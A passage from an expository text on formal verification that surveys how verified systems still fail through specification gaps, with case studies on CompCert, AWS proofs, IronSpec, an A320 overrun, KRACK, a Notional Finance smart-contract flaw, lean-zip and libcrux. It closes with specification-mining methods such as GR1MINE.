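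The missing limit is a small example of the model gap described earlier. A tool outside the proof happened to catch the error, so users got a failed build rather than an incorrect program.

The team tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no bugs in its middle end, the part of a compiler that rearranges code to make it faster. CompCert's middle end is proved correct. Every other compiler the team tested had bugs in this part. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) cites a later testing tool, Orion, that found 147 bugs in GCC and LLVM and none in CompCert.

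Csmith's programs did not use floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so its results do not cover those features. Csmith would also miss a mistake that every compiler made in the same way. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer, which suggests that such shared mistakes are rare. They attribute this to differences in how compilers represent programs internally. Projects can rarely compare specifications in this way, because they usually have only one.

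### Re-checking the AWS C library

Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) verified a basic C library, aws-c-common, by writing a "unit proof" for each function. This is a short C program that describes the permitted inputs, calls the function, and asserts what should be true afterwards. The checker CBMC examines all permitted inputs up to a certain size. In *Verifying Verified Code*, Priya, Zhou and colleagues (2021) spent a year adapting these proofs to other tools. They moved all 169 to the checker SeaHorn, 153 to KLEE (which explores a program's possible paths), and 146 to the fuzzer libFuzzer.

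They reported no new bugs in the library, although one function reads memory in a way that the C standard leaves undefined, and they did not know whether this affects the library in use. They did find several errors in the specifications:

- The definition of a valid byte buffer tested the buffer's length where it should have tested its capacity. It therefore accepted a buffer that claimed to have room for data but had no memory behind it.
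- One function multiplies two numbers and must report an error if the result is too large. The assertion tested whether their sum was too large.
- An "and" in place of an "or" put an assertion behind a condition that could never be true, so the checker never reached it.
- A simplified stand-in for a function that deletes an entry from a table did not reduce the table's count of entries.

A second simplification had hidden most of these errors. The multiplication proof allowed only two values for one of its inputs, zero and the largest possible number, because the full range took too long to check. The faulty assertion happened to be true for both values. SeaHorn could handle the full range, and it produced a counterexample as soon as the team removed the restriction. The team found the buffer error after changing its model of memory allocation so that a request could fail. Replacing the stand-in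 with the real delete function exposed the incorrect count.

The unreachable assertion had been in the code for at least two years. AWS's coverage report showed that the line never ran, but apparently nobody acted on it. Priya and colleagues point out that some lines go unexecuted for legitimate reasons, so a coverage report gives no clear pass or fail verdict. Their vacuity check, which tests whether each assertion is reachable, gave a more definite result and found the mistake.

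Repairs can also go wrong. AWS replaced the faulty test for multiplication with a built-in function of CBMC. But the library's multiplication function uses the same built-in when compiled for CBMC. According to Priya and colleagues, the repaired proof therefore checks none of the code that the library actually runs.

The report about the byte buffer led AWS to review all its CBMC proofs. The review uncovered many more problems, so Priya and colleagues describe only some of the errors. Nearly all the errors they describe are clauses that were wrong or had no effect. Running an existing specification through another tool is a good way to find such clauses, but the new tool starts from the same requirements and adds none.

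### Testing the specification with IronSpec

Goldweber, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IronSpec*, set out to test specifications as programmers test code. They had in mind cases such as a flaw in a verified smart contract from Notional Finance, which a vacuous clause had concealed. IronSpec works with Dafny, the language that IronFleet uses, and combines three techniques. The paper illustrates the problem with a contract for sorting a list of whole numbers:

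for every position i except the last, output[i] ≤ output[i + 1]

A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this contract, because an empty list has no neighbouring numbers to compare. So does a program that turns [1, 6, 7, 2] into [1, 42, 100]. The contract needs another clause requiring the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Requiring "output = input" instead would be too strict, because a program could then satisfy the contract only when the list was already in order.

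The automatic sanity checker analyzes the contract without attempting a proof. It raises a high-severity flag if the postconditions never mention the input or don't constrain the output, a medium one if they constrain only part of the output, and a low one if they depend on only part of the input. The sorting contract gets a high flag because it never mentions the input. The check takes little compute but is easy to satisfy. If the author added that the output must be no longer than the input, the contract would mention both, but a function that always returns an empty list would still satisfy it.

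**Spec-testing proofs** check a contract against specific inputs and outputs. Suppose a tester gives [42, 1, 500] as the input and [42, 500] as the output. The tester expects the contract to reject this pair and asks Dafny to prove that it does. The proof fails, but a verifier can also fail to prove true statements, so the tester then asks Dafny to prove that the contract accepts the pair. This proof succeeds, which confirms the bug. Testers can also check that a contract accepts good outputs, which catches contracts that are too strict.

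Goldweber and colleagues wrote 70 of these proofs for five small specifications in which they had planted bugs. Only 21 needed extra steps to help the verifier, averaging 1.7 lines each, and together the proofs exposed every planted bug. The result is weaker than it sounds because the same team planted the bugs and wrote the tests, whereas a tester looking for an unknown omission has to think of a case that reveals it.

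**Mutation** removes some of that burden. It requires a program that already has a successful proof. Let S be the set of behaviours that the specification allows and P the set that the program can produce. The proof establishes that P ⊆ S, meaning that everything the program does is allowed. IronSpec makes one small change to the specification, such as replacing ≤ with <, which gives a new set S′. It leaves the program and the proof as they were and puts the changed specification through three filters:

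1. If S ⊆ S′, the new specification is no stricter than the old one. The program is bound to satisfy it, so IronSpec discards it.
2. If the change makes the specification vacuous, IronSpec discards it.
3. IronSpec runs the whole proof again with the new specification. If the proof fails, IronSpec discards the change.

A change that survives shows that P ⊆ S′. The original specification therefore allows some behaviours, those in S but not in S′, that the program never produces. A person then decides whether the specification should have forbidden them. To shorten the list, IronSpec groups related survivors and shows only the strictest in each group. (For preconditions it looks for looser versions instead of stricter ones.)

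The program that always returns an empty list still satisfies the sorting contract when ≤ is replaced with <, because an empty list is also in strictly increasing order. This surviving mutation might well lead a tester to ask why a sorting program never outputs the same number twice. A correct sorting program fails the changed contract, because lists can contain repeats. When the team tried a faulty sorting contract with a correct program, none of 50 mutations survived, which they attribute to extra conditions inside the program's proof. Even without those conditions, changing one symbol in "the output is in order" will not produce the missing clause about keeping the same numbers.

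### Ten bugs in six real systems

The team applied IronSpec to 14 specifications. They wrote six themselves, took two small faulty ones from earlier research, and took the other six from real, open-source verified systems. All six real systems had at least one specification bug, and the systems' authors confirmed all ten that the team found:

| Source of the first hint | Bugs | Systems |
|---|---|---|
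| Sanity checker | 5 | TrueSat, a logic solver (2); AWS Encryption SDK (2); a specification for the blockchain Ethereum (1) |
| Spec-testing proofs | 3 | QBFT, a protocol for agreeing on new blocks in a blockchain |
| Mutation | 2 | A protocol for groups of Ethereum validators; daisy-nfsd, a file server |

The AWS library's contracts for encryption and decryption required so little that a function returning a single zero byte for every input would have passed. In daisy-nfsd, two operations could have answered every request with an error and still met their specifications, much like a door controller that never opens the doors. The daisy-nfsd developers already knew of this weakness. The programs behind the five bugs found with the sanity checker appeared to be correct, so those bugs show what the proofs would have let through after a bad edit rather than failures in use.

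The QBFT bugs were in the environment assumptions. The protocol must work even if some participating machines are malicious, so its specification includes a model of what an attacker can do. That model wrongly prevented the attacker from forwarding some signatures it had received. It also wrongly allowed the attacker to send honest machines' signatures without having received them, and a related function for creating blocks had too few constraints. The original safety proof had succeeded only because the restriction on forwarding cancelled out the other mistakes. When the team lifted that restriction, the proof failed, and they constructed a run that violated the safety property.

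In both blockchain protocols, all the surviving mutations changed only the model of the environment, so an auditor who read just the safety property would have missed these bugs.

Across all the specifications, 61 mutations survived, and Goldweber and colleagues classify 13 of them, about one in five, as false alarms because the specification was loose on purpose. The artificial examples lower that rate. All 13 false alarms came from the real systems, which accounted for only 25 of the survivors, so a developer working on real software should expect about half the hints to be false alarms.

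The work took hours or days. The team confirmed the daisy-nfsd bug within one to two hours of first opening the code. Writing a full set of tests took from a few hours to several days, and the two blockchain protocols took the longest. Mutating one part of either protocol took 80 to 191 minutes on a cluster of 21 servers, and interpreting a surviving mutant took from tens of minutes to hours.

IronSpec treats a specification bug as a mismatch between what the developer intended and what the developer wrote. This definition works well for sorting and encryption, where any competent tester knows what the program is for. It does not help with a hazard the developer never considered, such as fire in the door example, because the specification still matches what the developer intended.

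### Deployed systems and the limits of counting

We can't calculate what share of the omissions these studies found, because nobody knows how many the systems contain. Two teams could estimate the total by searching the same specification separately, though none of these studies tried this. If each team found ten omissions and five were the same, a standard estimate would put the total at about twenty (10 × 10 ÷ 5). The estimate would be too low if both teams tended to miss the same omissions.

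The samples are also small, and the people looking for bugs were unusually well qualified. Fonseca and colleagues looked at three systems, and the six real systems in the IronSpec study all had public code in a single language. Priya and colleagues knew SeaHorn very well and improved it during the project. An ordinary development team would probably find fewer bugs in the same specifications. The counts do establish that specifications written by experts, with complete proofs, can lack clauses that those experts agree are missing.

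Huang and colleagues surveyed more systems in less depth. Through published work and a questionnaire, they identified 32 verified systems that people use, begun between 1989 and 2021, and collected what each project had reported. Twenty-two of the systems depended on unverified elements. CoCon, a system for managing conference papers, had a proof of confidentiality, but a bug in its unverified web interface made privacy violations possible. Manual inspection of Ironclad Apps, a set of secure server programs, revealed three bugs in the specifications. The survey relies largely on projects' own accounts, which usually report successes, and Huang and colleagues had difficulty finding out whether developers verified later updates.

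Most of the faults described so far would corrupt data or stop a server. Two projects in the survey concern physical safety, as the train doors example does. In one, researchers analysed the emergency software of a Dutch road tunnel that was already in service. They used a relative of temporal logic to write requirements, such as that the tunnel always enters its emergency state in a real emergency and can always return to normal. A doctoral student built and analysed the model in two weeks. This revealed a deadlock, a state in which the software gets stuck, that testing and code review had missed. A rare combination of timing and events caused it.

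The other is the driverless shuttle at Roissy airport near Paris. Its developers proved that the control software matched a formal model, but they had to compare the model by hand with requirements written in ordinary language. The comparison took considerable effort and revealed errors, and the developers were still not completely sure that the model expressed what the shuttle needed to do.

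## Five documented omissions, from aircraft braking to verified cryptography

Five well-documented cases show how one missing requirement leads to a failure, which a count of bugs does little to explain. The earliest is about the requirements for an airliner's braking system and involves no formally verified software. In the other four, someone had proved at least one property of the system.

### The Warsaw overrun

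On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 arriving from Frankfurt, ran off the end of the runway at Warsaw and hit an embankment. Of the 70 people on board, one pilot and one passenger died. The official accident report, which the University of Bielefeld (1996) transcribed and put online, describes the conditions under which the aircraft's braking equipment could operate.

Besides its wheel brakes, an A320 has ground spoilers, panels on the wings that rise to reduce lift, and thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Both are dangerous in flight, so the designers made them depend on evidence that the aircraft had landed:

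- The spoilers extend only if both main landing gear legs carry at least 6,300 kg, enough to compress their shock absorbers, or if the wheels on both legs turn faster than 72 knots.
- The reversers deploy only if the shock absorbers on both legs are compressed.

In LTL, the spoiler condition is G(spoilers → (pressedL ∧ pressedR) ∨ (fastL ∧ fastR)), where L and R stand for the left and right legs. The crew could not override either condition.

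Other pilots had warned of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and the crew approached about 20 knots faster than normal, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. They also banked to the right against the crosswind. The right leg touched down 770 metres along the runway at a ground speed of 170 knots. The left leg registered contact nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. In between, the nose wheel came down and the crew selected full reverse, but neither the spoilers nor the reversers moved. Once the left leg took weight, the spoilers rose fully within two seconds and the reversers reached full power in about five. The aircraft left the 2,800-metre runway at 72 knots. (The report contradicts itself about the wheel brakes. Its narrative makes them depend on a wheel speed of 72 knots, and its description of the system denies this.)

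The equipment met its conditions throughout, but those conditions only state when it must not operate. The missing clause is a deadline, such as G(landed ∧ selected → F[0,2] spoilers), with time in seconds. No sensor detects "landed" directly, so the designers assumed that an aircraft on the runway soon puts weight on both legs or spins the wheels on both. At Warsaw that assumption was false for nine seconds.

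Suppose an author now defines "landed" as weight on at least one main leg. With the right leg down and the left one in the air, the deadline requires the spoilers to extend, but the original condition forbids it. A realizability check would report this conflict. Someone who understands landings would still have to decide whether weight on one leg is enough evidence of a landing, given that aircraft bounce.

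A rough calculation suggests how much the delay mattered. After the left leg touched down, the aircraft slowed from 79 to 37 metres per second over 1,275 metres, an average deceleration of (79² − 37²) / (2 × 1,275), or about 1.9 m/s². The same deceleration from the first touchdown, at 87 metres per second, would have stopped it in about 1,990 metres, some 40 metres short of the runway's end. That margin is too thin to show that earlier braking would have prevented the overrun, because the runway was under water and the wheels grip less while the wings still carry part of the weight. The report gives most weight to the crew's decisions. They landed with a tailwind well above the 10-knot limit, although they could still have abandoned the landing. The report lists the braking design as a limit on what they could do afterwards.

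### WPA2 and the reinstalled key

WPA2 is a security protocol for Wi-Fi networks. When a phone joins a network, it and the access point exchange four messages, called the four-way handshake. Each side contributes a random number, and both combine the two numbers with a secret they already share to get a fresh session key. The phone then installs the key and starts encrypting traffic with it.

Each packet also gets a number, called a nonce, that must never repeat under the same key. The key and nonce together generate a string of bits, k, which the sender combines with the message by exclusive or (⊕), an operation that cancels itself when applied twice. If two packets p₁ and p₂ use the same nonce, they use the same k, and an eavesdropper who records both encrypted packets can compute

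(p₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (p₂ ⊕ k) = p₁ ⊕ p₂.

Anyone who can guess p₁, which may be a standard web request, now has p₂ as well, without ever learning the key.

In 2017, Vanhoef and Piessens's *Key Reinstallation Attacks* showed how to force such repeats, using a technique that became known as KRACK. An access point resends its third message if it gets no answer. A phone that received the copy would reinstall the same key and reset its nonce to the starting value. An attacker within radio range could cause this by holding back the phone's answer. According to a white paper of the same name, the damage depended on the encryption method. With CCMP, one of the methods WPA2 supports, the attacker could decrypt packets, take over connections and insert malicious content into unencrypted web pages.

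The handshake was 14 years old. According to slides that Vanhoef (2017) presented to the Wi-Fi Alliance, the industry body for Wi-Fi, a 2005 proof established that the session key stays secret. In his conference slides, Vanhoef adds that researchers had also proved the encryption protocol secure. KRACK contradicts neither result, because the attacker does not learn the session key and the security of the encryption depends on nonces that do not repeat. Nobody had proved that the handshake would not cause nonces to repeat.

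For each session key k, the missing clause is

G(install_k → X G ¬install_k).

Once a device has installed a key, it never installs that key again. It can still answer a repeated third message, which it must do in case its first answer was lost. The handshake's secrecy property has no term for installing a key, so the omission there is one of vocabulary. In the encryption proof, it is a false environment assumption. A clause closer to the hazard would forbid a device from ever sending two different packets under the same key and nonce. That would also cover a programming error that resets the nonce without reinstalling the key.

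*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (2020) presented the first model detailed enough to detect the KRACK attacks, three years after those attacks had shown which details mattered. The model adds the missing ability for an attacker to exploit repeated nonces, and it covers the handshake, the encryption and several mechanisms that interact with them. The KRACK attacks appear in the model when countermeasures are left out, and the researchers proved that the keys stay secure when suitable countermeasures are included. The work took about 12 person-months, much of it spent on understanding a standard of more than three thousand pages.

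### Notional Finance and the check that could not fail

Notional Finance runs a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain. Its smart contracts, programs that hold users' money and enforce loan terms, require borrowers to deposit collateral first. In January 2022, a security researcher reported a way to make the contracts count one deposit twice.

The contracts recorded an account's currencies in two places. Most went on a list of active currencies. An account could also switch on a special portfolio meant for professional traders, which had a single "bitmap currency" of its own. The collateral calculation added up both records, so no currency should ever have appeared in both. Immunefi's *Notional Double Counting Free Collateral Bugfix Review*, from the company that runs the bounty platform the researcher used, gives the steps of an attack:

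1. Switch on the special portfolio with some other currency, such as ether.
2. Deposit DAI, a digital currency tied to the dollar. The contract adds DAI to the active list.
3. Change the bitmap currency to DAI. The contract fails to take DAI off the list.
4. Borrow against twice the real deposit.

A deposit of 100 DAI would thus count as 200. On a private copy of the blockchain, the researcher used the flaw to drain all 26.2 million DAI from Notional's DAI market. Nobody lost money on the real blockchain. Notional disabled the function within an hour and paid the researcher $1 million plus 100,000 of its own tokens.

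The clause needed here is short: for every currency c, G ¬(bitmap_c ∧ listed_c). The contract stores both facts, so the existing vocabulary could express the clause. According to Notional's *Critical Bug Payout Report*, someone had written a formal check specifically to detect this flaw but had constructed it incorrectly. Three outside audits also missed the flaw.

Goldweber and colleagues cite an analysis whose title calls the vacuous clause a "tautological invariant", meaning a condition that is true in every state of any contract. An invented example is "if DAI is on the list, then DAI is on the list or ether is the bitmap currency". This condition mentions the relevant terms, but no bug could violate it.

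Of the four kinds of omission, this is closest to having the words to describe a hazard but writing no clause about it, since a tautology forbids nothing. Somebody had already listed the hazard, so more brainstorming about what could go wrong would not have helped, but a mechanical check might have. Certora's *Common Pitfalls*, part of the documentation for a tool that verifies smart contracts, describes an option that proves each rule twice to catch rules whose starting conditions no input can meet. A tautology needs a different test, because inputs may be able to meet its starting conditions. An engineer can discard the contract's code and let the variables take any values. If the clause still holds, the proof did not depend on anything in the contract.

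Notional's fix left the collateral calculation unchanged and removed the third step of the attack by preventing accounts from changing their bitmap currency once it is set. This narrows the specification gap by blocking an action, as a mechanical lock on a train door does.

### lean-zip and its unproved surroundings

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a program for compressing and unpacking files, and proved theorems about it in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. One of the main theorems is that for any data shorter than 2³⁰ bytes (one gigabyte) and any compression level,

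decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.

On its own, the theorem would also hold for two functions that return their input unchanged, but other proofs in lean-zip cover the compression format and its checksums. The theorem applies only to data that lean-zip itself compressed, so it does not cover malicious files from strangers.

In April 2026 the blogger kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, described having the AI agent Claude attack the program. The blogger first deleted the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, for a total of 105,823,818 runs, and wrote 48 attack files based on known flaws in zlib, the standard C compression library. It found no memory fault in the verified code but found two bugs outside it.

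One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. A ZIP file's header gives the size of each compressed item, and lean-zip tried to allocate that much memory without checking the number against the size of the file. A 156-byte file whose header listed a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) therefore crashed the program. The original lean-zip has no theorems about its archive reader.

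The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every running Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping. Arithmetic on a 64-bit machine wraps around at 2⁶⁴, so for n = 2⁶⁴ − 1 the result is

24 + 2⁶⁴ − 1 = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps to 23.

The runtime then reserves 23 bytes but tries to read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into that space, and any excess overwrites neighbouring memory. All versions of Lean 4 had this bug at the time, and a fix was awaiting approval.

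Both bugs are in parts that nobody had proved correct, and the runtime belongs to the trusted computing base of every Lean proof. For the archive reader, the missing clause is that whenever it requests memory for an item of n bytes, n is no larger than the file. This clause would also have stopped malicious ZIP files from triggering the runtime bug, since a 156-byte file cannot contain 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. The runtime still needs its own precondition, 24 + n < 2⁶⁴, because other programs can trigger the overflow, as the blogger did in five lines of Lean.

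The clean result for the verified code is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence for the value of the theorems than it may seem. Lean's type system prevents most memory faults in any Lean program, with or without theorems, as Claude noted in its assessment of the code. The tools also tested mainly for crashes and memory errors, so a decompressor that returned the wrong data without an error might have passed all 106 million runs. The theorem rules out that failure, at least for files that lean-zip compressed.

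### The libcrux dispute

Cryspen, a cryptographic software company, publishes a library called libcrux. It includes an implementation of ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key that is meant to resist quantum computers. In *Verified ML-KEM (Kyber) in Rust*, Bhargavan, Kiefer and Tamvada (2024) announced that they had formally verified this implementation. The proofs compare the code with a mathematical specification written in the proof language F* to match the published standard, FIPS 203.

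In February 2026, a security firm published Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code*, which reports two errors in that specification and one in a proof. One error concerns rounding. ML-KEM compresses numbers below q = 3329 to d bits and later expands them again. The standard defines the expansion of y as q·y / 2^d, rounded to the nearest whole number. To round in whole-number arithmetic, one adds half the divisor before dividing and discards the remainder:

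⌊(q·y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋

The specification's decompression formula added 1664 instead of 2^(d−1). Someone had apparently copied 1664 from compression, where it is correct because compression divides by 3329. For d = 4 and y = 1, the specification gives 312 where the standard gives 208. Symbolic Software slightly exaggerates in saying that the two formulas disagree on every input for every d that ML-KEM uses. When d is 11, they disagree on 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs, and both turn 0 into 0.

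The other specification error is in encryption. ML-KEM multiplies polynomials quickly by converting them to another representation, and must convert the product back before adding anything to it. The specification omitted that last conversion, although it included the same step in decryption thirty lines later. The third error is the lemma, or small supporting theorem, that certain 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4095, all fit in a single bit.

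In both specification errors the program was right, so an attempt to prove that it matched the specification should have failed and exposed the error. According to Symbolic Software, nobody made that attempt. The project's build files marked the relevant modules as "admitted", which tells F* to accept their statements without checking them, while a status page listed the modules as verified. A sound checker would have rejected any proof that correct code computes an incorrect function, which contradicts Symbolic Software's argument that even complete proofs would only have shown the code to be correct against the wrong definition.

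These errors fit the four kinds of omission poorly, because the specification did have clauses for rounding and encryption, but they were wrong. The nearest match is the unproved part of a system, since every admitted module joins the trusted computing base whether or not anyone labels it. Temporal logic adds nothing here, because these are ordinary mathematical functions. Encrypting a message according to the specification, decrypting it and comparing the result with the original would have almost always exposed the missing conversion.

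In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Cryspen's chief research scientist, Bhargavan (2026), wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code and that he would be very interested to hear of one. The article appeared before Symbolic Software published the three errors, so it does not address them. It describes libcrux as a young, pre-release library that is only partly verified, and lists what the proofs assume to be correct, including the compiler, the verification tools and the system libraries.

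Bhargavan also reports on HACL*, an older verified library used in Firefox and Linux, whose 245,000 lines of F* produce 135,000 lines of C and assembly code. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in the small amount of unverified supporting code. Bhargavan writes that every change must pass verification of all the code before Cryspen accepts it, but Symbolic Software cites lines in the public build files that switch off checking for slow modules by default.

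Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software later collected the findings in *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026). The June 2026 revision counts thirteen vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. One of those four is an error that Symbolic Software (2026) found in the proofs for ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. The tally supports Bhargavan's claim that bugs collect in unverified code. Kobeissi places the bug that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal there too. But the tally also means that "no bugs in the verified code" soon stopped being an accurate description of libcrux. Kobeissi found the same types of failure around Amazon's verified cryptographic library, though the two projects differed considerably in how they documented and ran their proofs.

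Bertie is Cryspen's implementation of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026) reports that Bertie's client accepted any certificate a server presented, even though researchers had verified cryptographic properties of its handshake. An impostor could therefore make its own certificate and pass for any website. The missing clause is G(connected → certified), where "certified" means that a trusted authority has vouched for this server under this name.

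Most public information about the dispute comes from Symbolic Software, which sells security services. Symbolic Software complains that Cryspen closed the fixes it proposed, blocked its account, called its disclosures irresponsible and later used the fixes without credit. In his article, Bhargavan asks reviewers to email vulnerability reports and be patient while Cryspen investigates. The dispute doesn't affect the rounding formula, which anyone can check by hand.

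### Selection and hindsight

All five cases were documented because there was a crash or because someone looked for a flaw and found one. The aircraft at Warsaw had completed 6,721 flight cycles, but there are no accident reports for landings on which the spoilers deployed on time, or for flights on which the same conditions kept the reversers shut in the air. Someone who looked only at the Warsaw accident might therefore think that relaxing those conditions would carry no risk. For the same reason, we cannot estimate from these five cases how often specifications have dangerous gaps.

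People are also more likely to publish flaws when they have an incentive to. The Notional researcher earned a bounty, and both parties to the libcrux dispute have businesses to promote. Flaws that a company finds and fixes privately are much less likely to become known.

Hindsight makes the missing clauses look easier to find than they were. The one for WPA2 fits on a single line, but 14 years passed before anyone published an attack on the handshake that violated it. A reviewer in 2016 would have had to search thousands of pages of the standard and consider an enormous number of equally short clauses, nearly all of them harmless to leave out. Even after a failure, more than one clause can be considered the missing one. A specification that forbade landing with an 18-knot tailwind would have prevented the Warsaw accident just as well as one that set a deadline for deploying the spoilers.

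A fairer test of an auditing method would use specifications as they stood before anyone knew of a failure, mixed with others that have no known gap. Reviewers would not know which were which, and the organisers would count false alarms as well as hits.

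## Mining specifications from recorded behaviour

Logs and simulations record what a system has done, including behaviour its specification's author never considered. Specification mining infers formulas from these records. *Mining Specifications* (2002), which formulated the problem, describes a tool that observes running programs and summarises their frequent patterns of interaction as state machines. This assumes that a working program has been debugged enough to give "strong hints of correct protocols". The state machines also exposed serious bugs.

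Most of this research is meant for systems that have no specification. An auditor already has one, φ, and can use mining to look for what it lacks. For each mined formula ψ, a solver searches for a trace that satisfies φ and violates ψ. If no such trace exists, φ already implies ψ. If the solver finds one, ψ may be a missing clause, and someone has to decide whether the behaviour in the trace is dangerous or only unusual.

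### The mining problem

The standard version of the problem, as Neider and Roy (2025) define it in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, starts with a set P of traces that show desired behaviour and a set N of traces that show undesired behaviour. The task is to find a formula ψ such that

- every trace in P satisfies ψ, and
- every trace in N violates ψ.

If no trace belongs to both sets, a solution always exists, but it may be worthless. Take any u in P and v in N. A chain of X operators can reach the first moment at which they differ, and a formula φ(u,v) can state what is true of u at that moment. For each u, join the formulas φ(u,v) for all v with "and", then join the results for all u with "or". The result separates P from N perfectly, but all it does is memorise the differences between the recorded traces. (Neider and Roy print "and" and "or" the other way round, which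 can fail once P holds two traces.)

For this reason they require the smallest formula that works, where size is the number of distinct subformulas. G(moving → closed) has size four: "moving", "closed", the implication and the whole formula. A small formula cannot list individual traces, so it must express a pattern the traces share.

Often there are no undesired traces. The smallest formula that fits the desired traces is then "true", which fits everything. One remedy, which Neider and Roy credit to Roy and colleagues, is to set a size limit and look for a formula within it that fits the desired traces, such that no stricter formula within the limit also fits them. Other methods allow for wrong labels by minimising the share of traces that the formula misclassifies.

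### Three train-door traces

Suppose a railway records four propositions: "moving", "closed", "aligned" (with a platform) and "emergency". In the table, "away" means not "aligned", and "emergency" is always false.

| Run | Label | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Station stop | Normal | moving, closed, away / stopped, closed, aligned / stopped, open, aligned / stopped, closed, aligned / moving, closed, away |
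| Train stops short and the doors open | Incident | moving, closed, away / stopped, closed, away / stopped, open, away / stopped, closed, away / moving, closed, away |
| Wait at a red signal | Normal | moving, closed, away / stopped, closed, away / moving, closed, away |

Begin with only the station stop and the incident. A simple miner can fill the template G(x → y), where x and y are each one of the four propositions or its opposite. Of the 64 ways to fill it, four are true of the station stop and false of the incident. They amount to two formulas, because each one also appears in its reversed form ("open → aligned" is equivalent to "away → closed"):

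- G(open → aligned): the doors open only at a platform.
- G(stopped → aligned): the train stops only at a platform.

The written specification, G(moving → closed), implies neither mined clause, so both are candidates. The clause about open doors matches a hazard on Thomas's list. The clause about stopping holds only by coincidence, since trains often have to wait between stations. No number of station stops like the one in the table would expose the mistake, but the trace of the single wait at a red signal rules out the clause about stopping and leaves only G(open → aligned).

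No mined clause includes an emergency condition. Because "emergency" is false throughout the recordings, G(emergency → open) and G(emergency → closed) both hold vacuously, and the recordings provide no basis for preferring either. The useful clause also lacks the emergency exception in the repair proposed earlier, G(¬aligned ∧ ¬emergency → closed).

### Templates and searches over structure

Many tools still mine formulas by filling in the blanks in a template the user supplies. Some tools allow blanks only for propositions, and others allow them for whole subformulas. The template reflects what the user knows about sensible requirements, but it also limits the search. For example, filling in G(x → y) with propositions can never produce a deadline.

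A more general method also searches over the structure of the formula. Neider and Roy's influential version uses a SAT solver, a program that searches for values of true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of constraints. For a given size n, some variables specify the operator or proposition at each of the formula's n nodes and how the nodes connect. Others record whether each node is true at each moment of each trace. The constraints enforce the rules of LTL and require the formula to be true of every trace in P and false of every trace in N. The tool starts at n = 1 and increases n by one each time the solver shows that no solution exists, so the first formula it finds is as small as possible.

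For the station stop and the incident, no formula of size one works because both traces begin in the same state. The size-two formula F aligned, which means that the train reaches a platform at some point, separates the two traces but has nothing to do with doors. The wait at the red signal rules it out. Keeping formulas small avoids memorising the data, but the resulting formula often captures an irrelevant difference between the traces.

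SAT searches also become slow as the traces and formulas grow. Neider and Roy describe faster tools that enumerate formulas in a carefully chosen order, but these usually don't guarantee finding the smallest one. Other methods train neural networks, which handle large and noisy data well but do not guarantee that the formula fits the traces.

### Separating assumptions from guarantees

These miners treat everything in a trace alike, whether the system or its environment controls it. GR1MINE, which Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues (2026) present in *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces*, keeps the two apart. It mines formulas of a type called GR(1), short for Generalized Reactivity of Rank 1:

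(A₀ ∧ G A₁ ∧ G F J₁ ∧ … ∧ G F Jₘ) → (B₀ ∧ G B₁ ∧ G F K₁ ∧ … ∧ G F Kₖ)

The left side contains assumptions about the environment, and the right side contains the system's guarantees. A₀ and B₀ describe the starting state, A₁ and B₁ must always hold, and each J and K must hold infinitely often. Each of these is a Boolean combination of propositions with no temporal operators of its own. The starting conditions and the clauses under G are optional.

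Because the temporal operators are fixed, the SAT solver only has to find the non-temporal parts of the specification. GR1MINE tries single propositions first and then longer combinations, varying the number of assumptions and guarantees at each length. It reuses information from the solver's failed attempts. A desired trace that meets all the assumptions must also meet all the guarantees. An undesired trace must meet all the assumptions and break at least one guarantee, so GR1MINE cannot attribute the failure to a violated environment assumption.

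Each assumption J may mention only inputs, and each guarantee K only outputs. This rules out assumptions that the system could make false, like the earlier G F(open ∧ ¬obstructed). An auditor can also compare the mined assumptions with the written ones, which isn't possible with the simpler miners.

Kouteili and colleagues tested GR1MINE on 120 known specifications. Sixty were GR(1) specifications, mostly of hardware protocols, and sixty came from a competition and did not have the GR(1) form. From each one they generated 20 desired and 20 undesired traces, all six steps long, and gave each tool three minutes on one processor core. They compared GR1MINE with ATLAS, an earlier miner, in two settings:

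| Tool | GR(1) specifications solved | Other specifications solved | Mined formulas that are realizable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR1MINE | 60 of 60 | 38 of 60 | 98 of 98 |
| ATLAS, any LTL formula | 33 of 60 | 18 of 60 | 39 of 51 |
| ATLAS, simplified GR(1) template | 22 of 60 | 1 of 60 | 23 of 23 |

One of the unrealizable formulas was F request, which no controller can guarantee because "request" is a signal from a device outside the controller. Most of the remaining formulas from the unrestricted version of ATLAS were trivial, much like F aligned in the train example.

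According to the paper's abstract, GR1MINE is more than 30 times as fast as other tools. On the 60 GR(1) specifications, GR1MINE took 595 seconds in total and unrestricted ATLAS took 6,561, a factor of 11, although the three-minute limit reduces ATLAS's total. For an audit, the meaning of "solved" matters more than the speed. A specification counts as solved if the mined formula separates its 40 traces, which is much easier than recovering the specification that generated them. As the train example shows, very different formulas can separate the same traces.

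### Data and timing

A trace of true-or-false facts omits numbers such as positions and speeds unless someone has already turned them into propositions. In *Mining Beyond the Bools* (2026), Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues extend mining to traces of numerical data. Their tool first works out how each variable changes from step to step, for example that a coordinate goes up or down by one. It then mines formulas that can include these changes and comparisons between variables.

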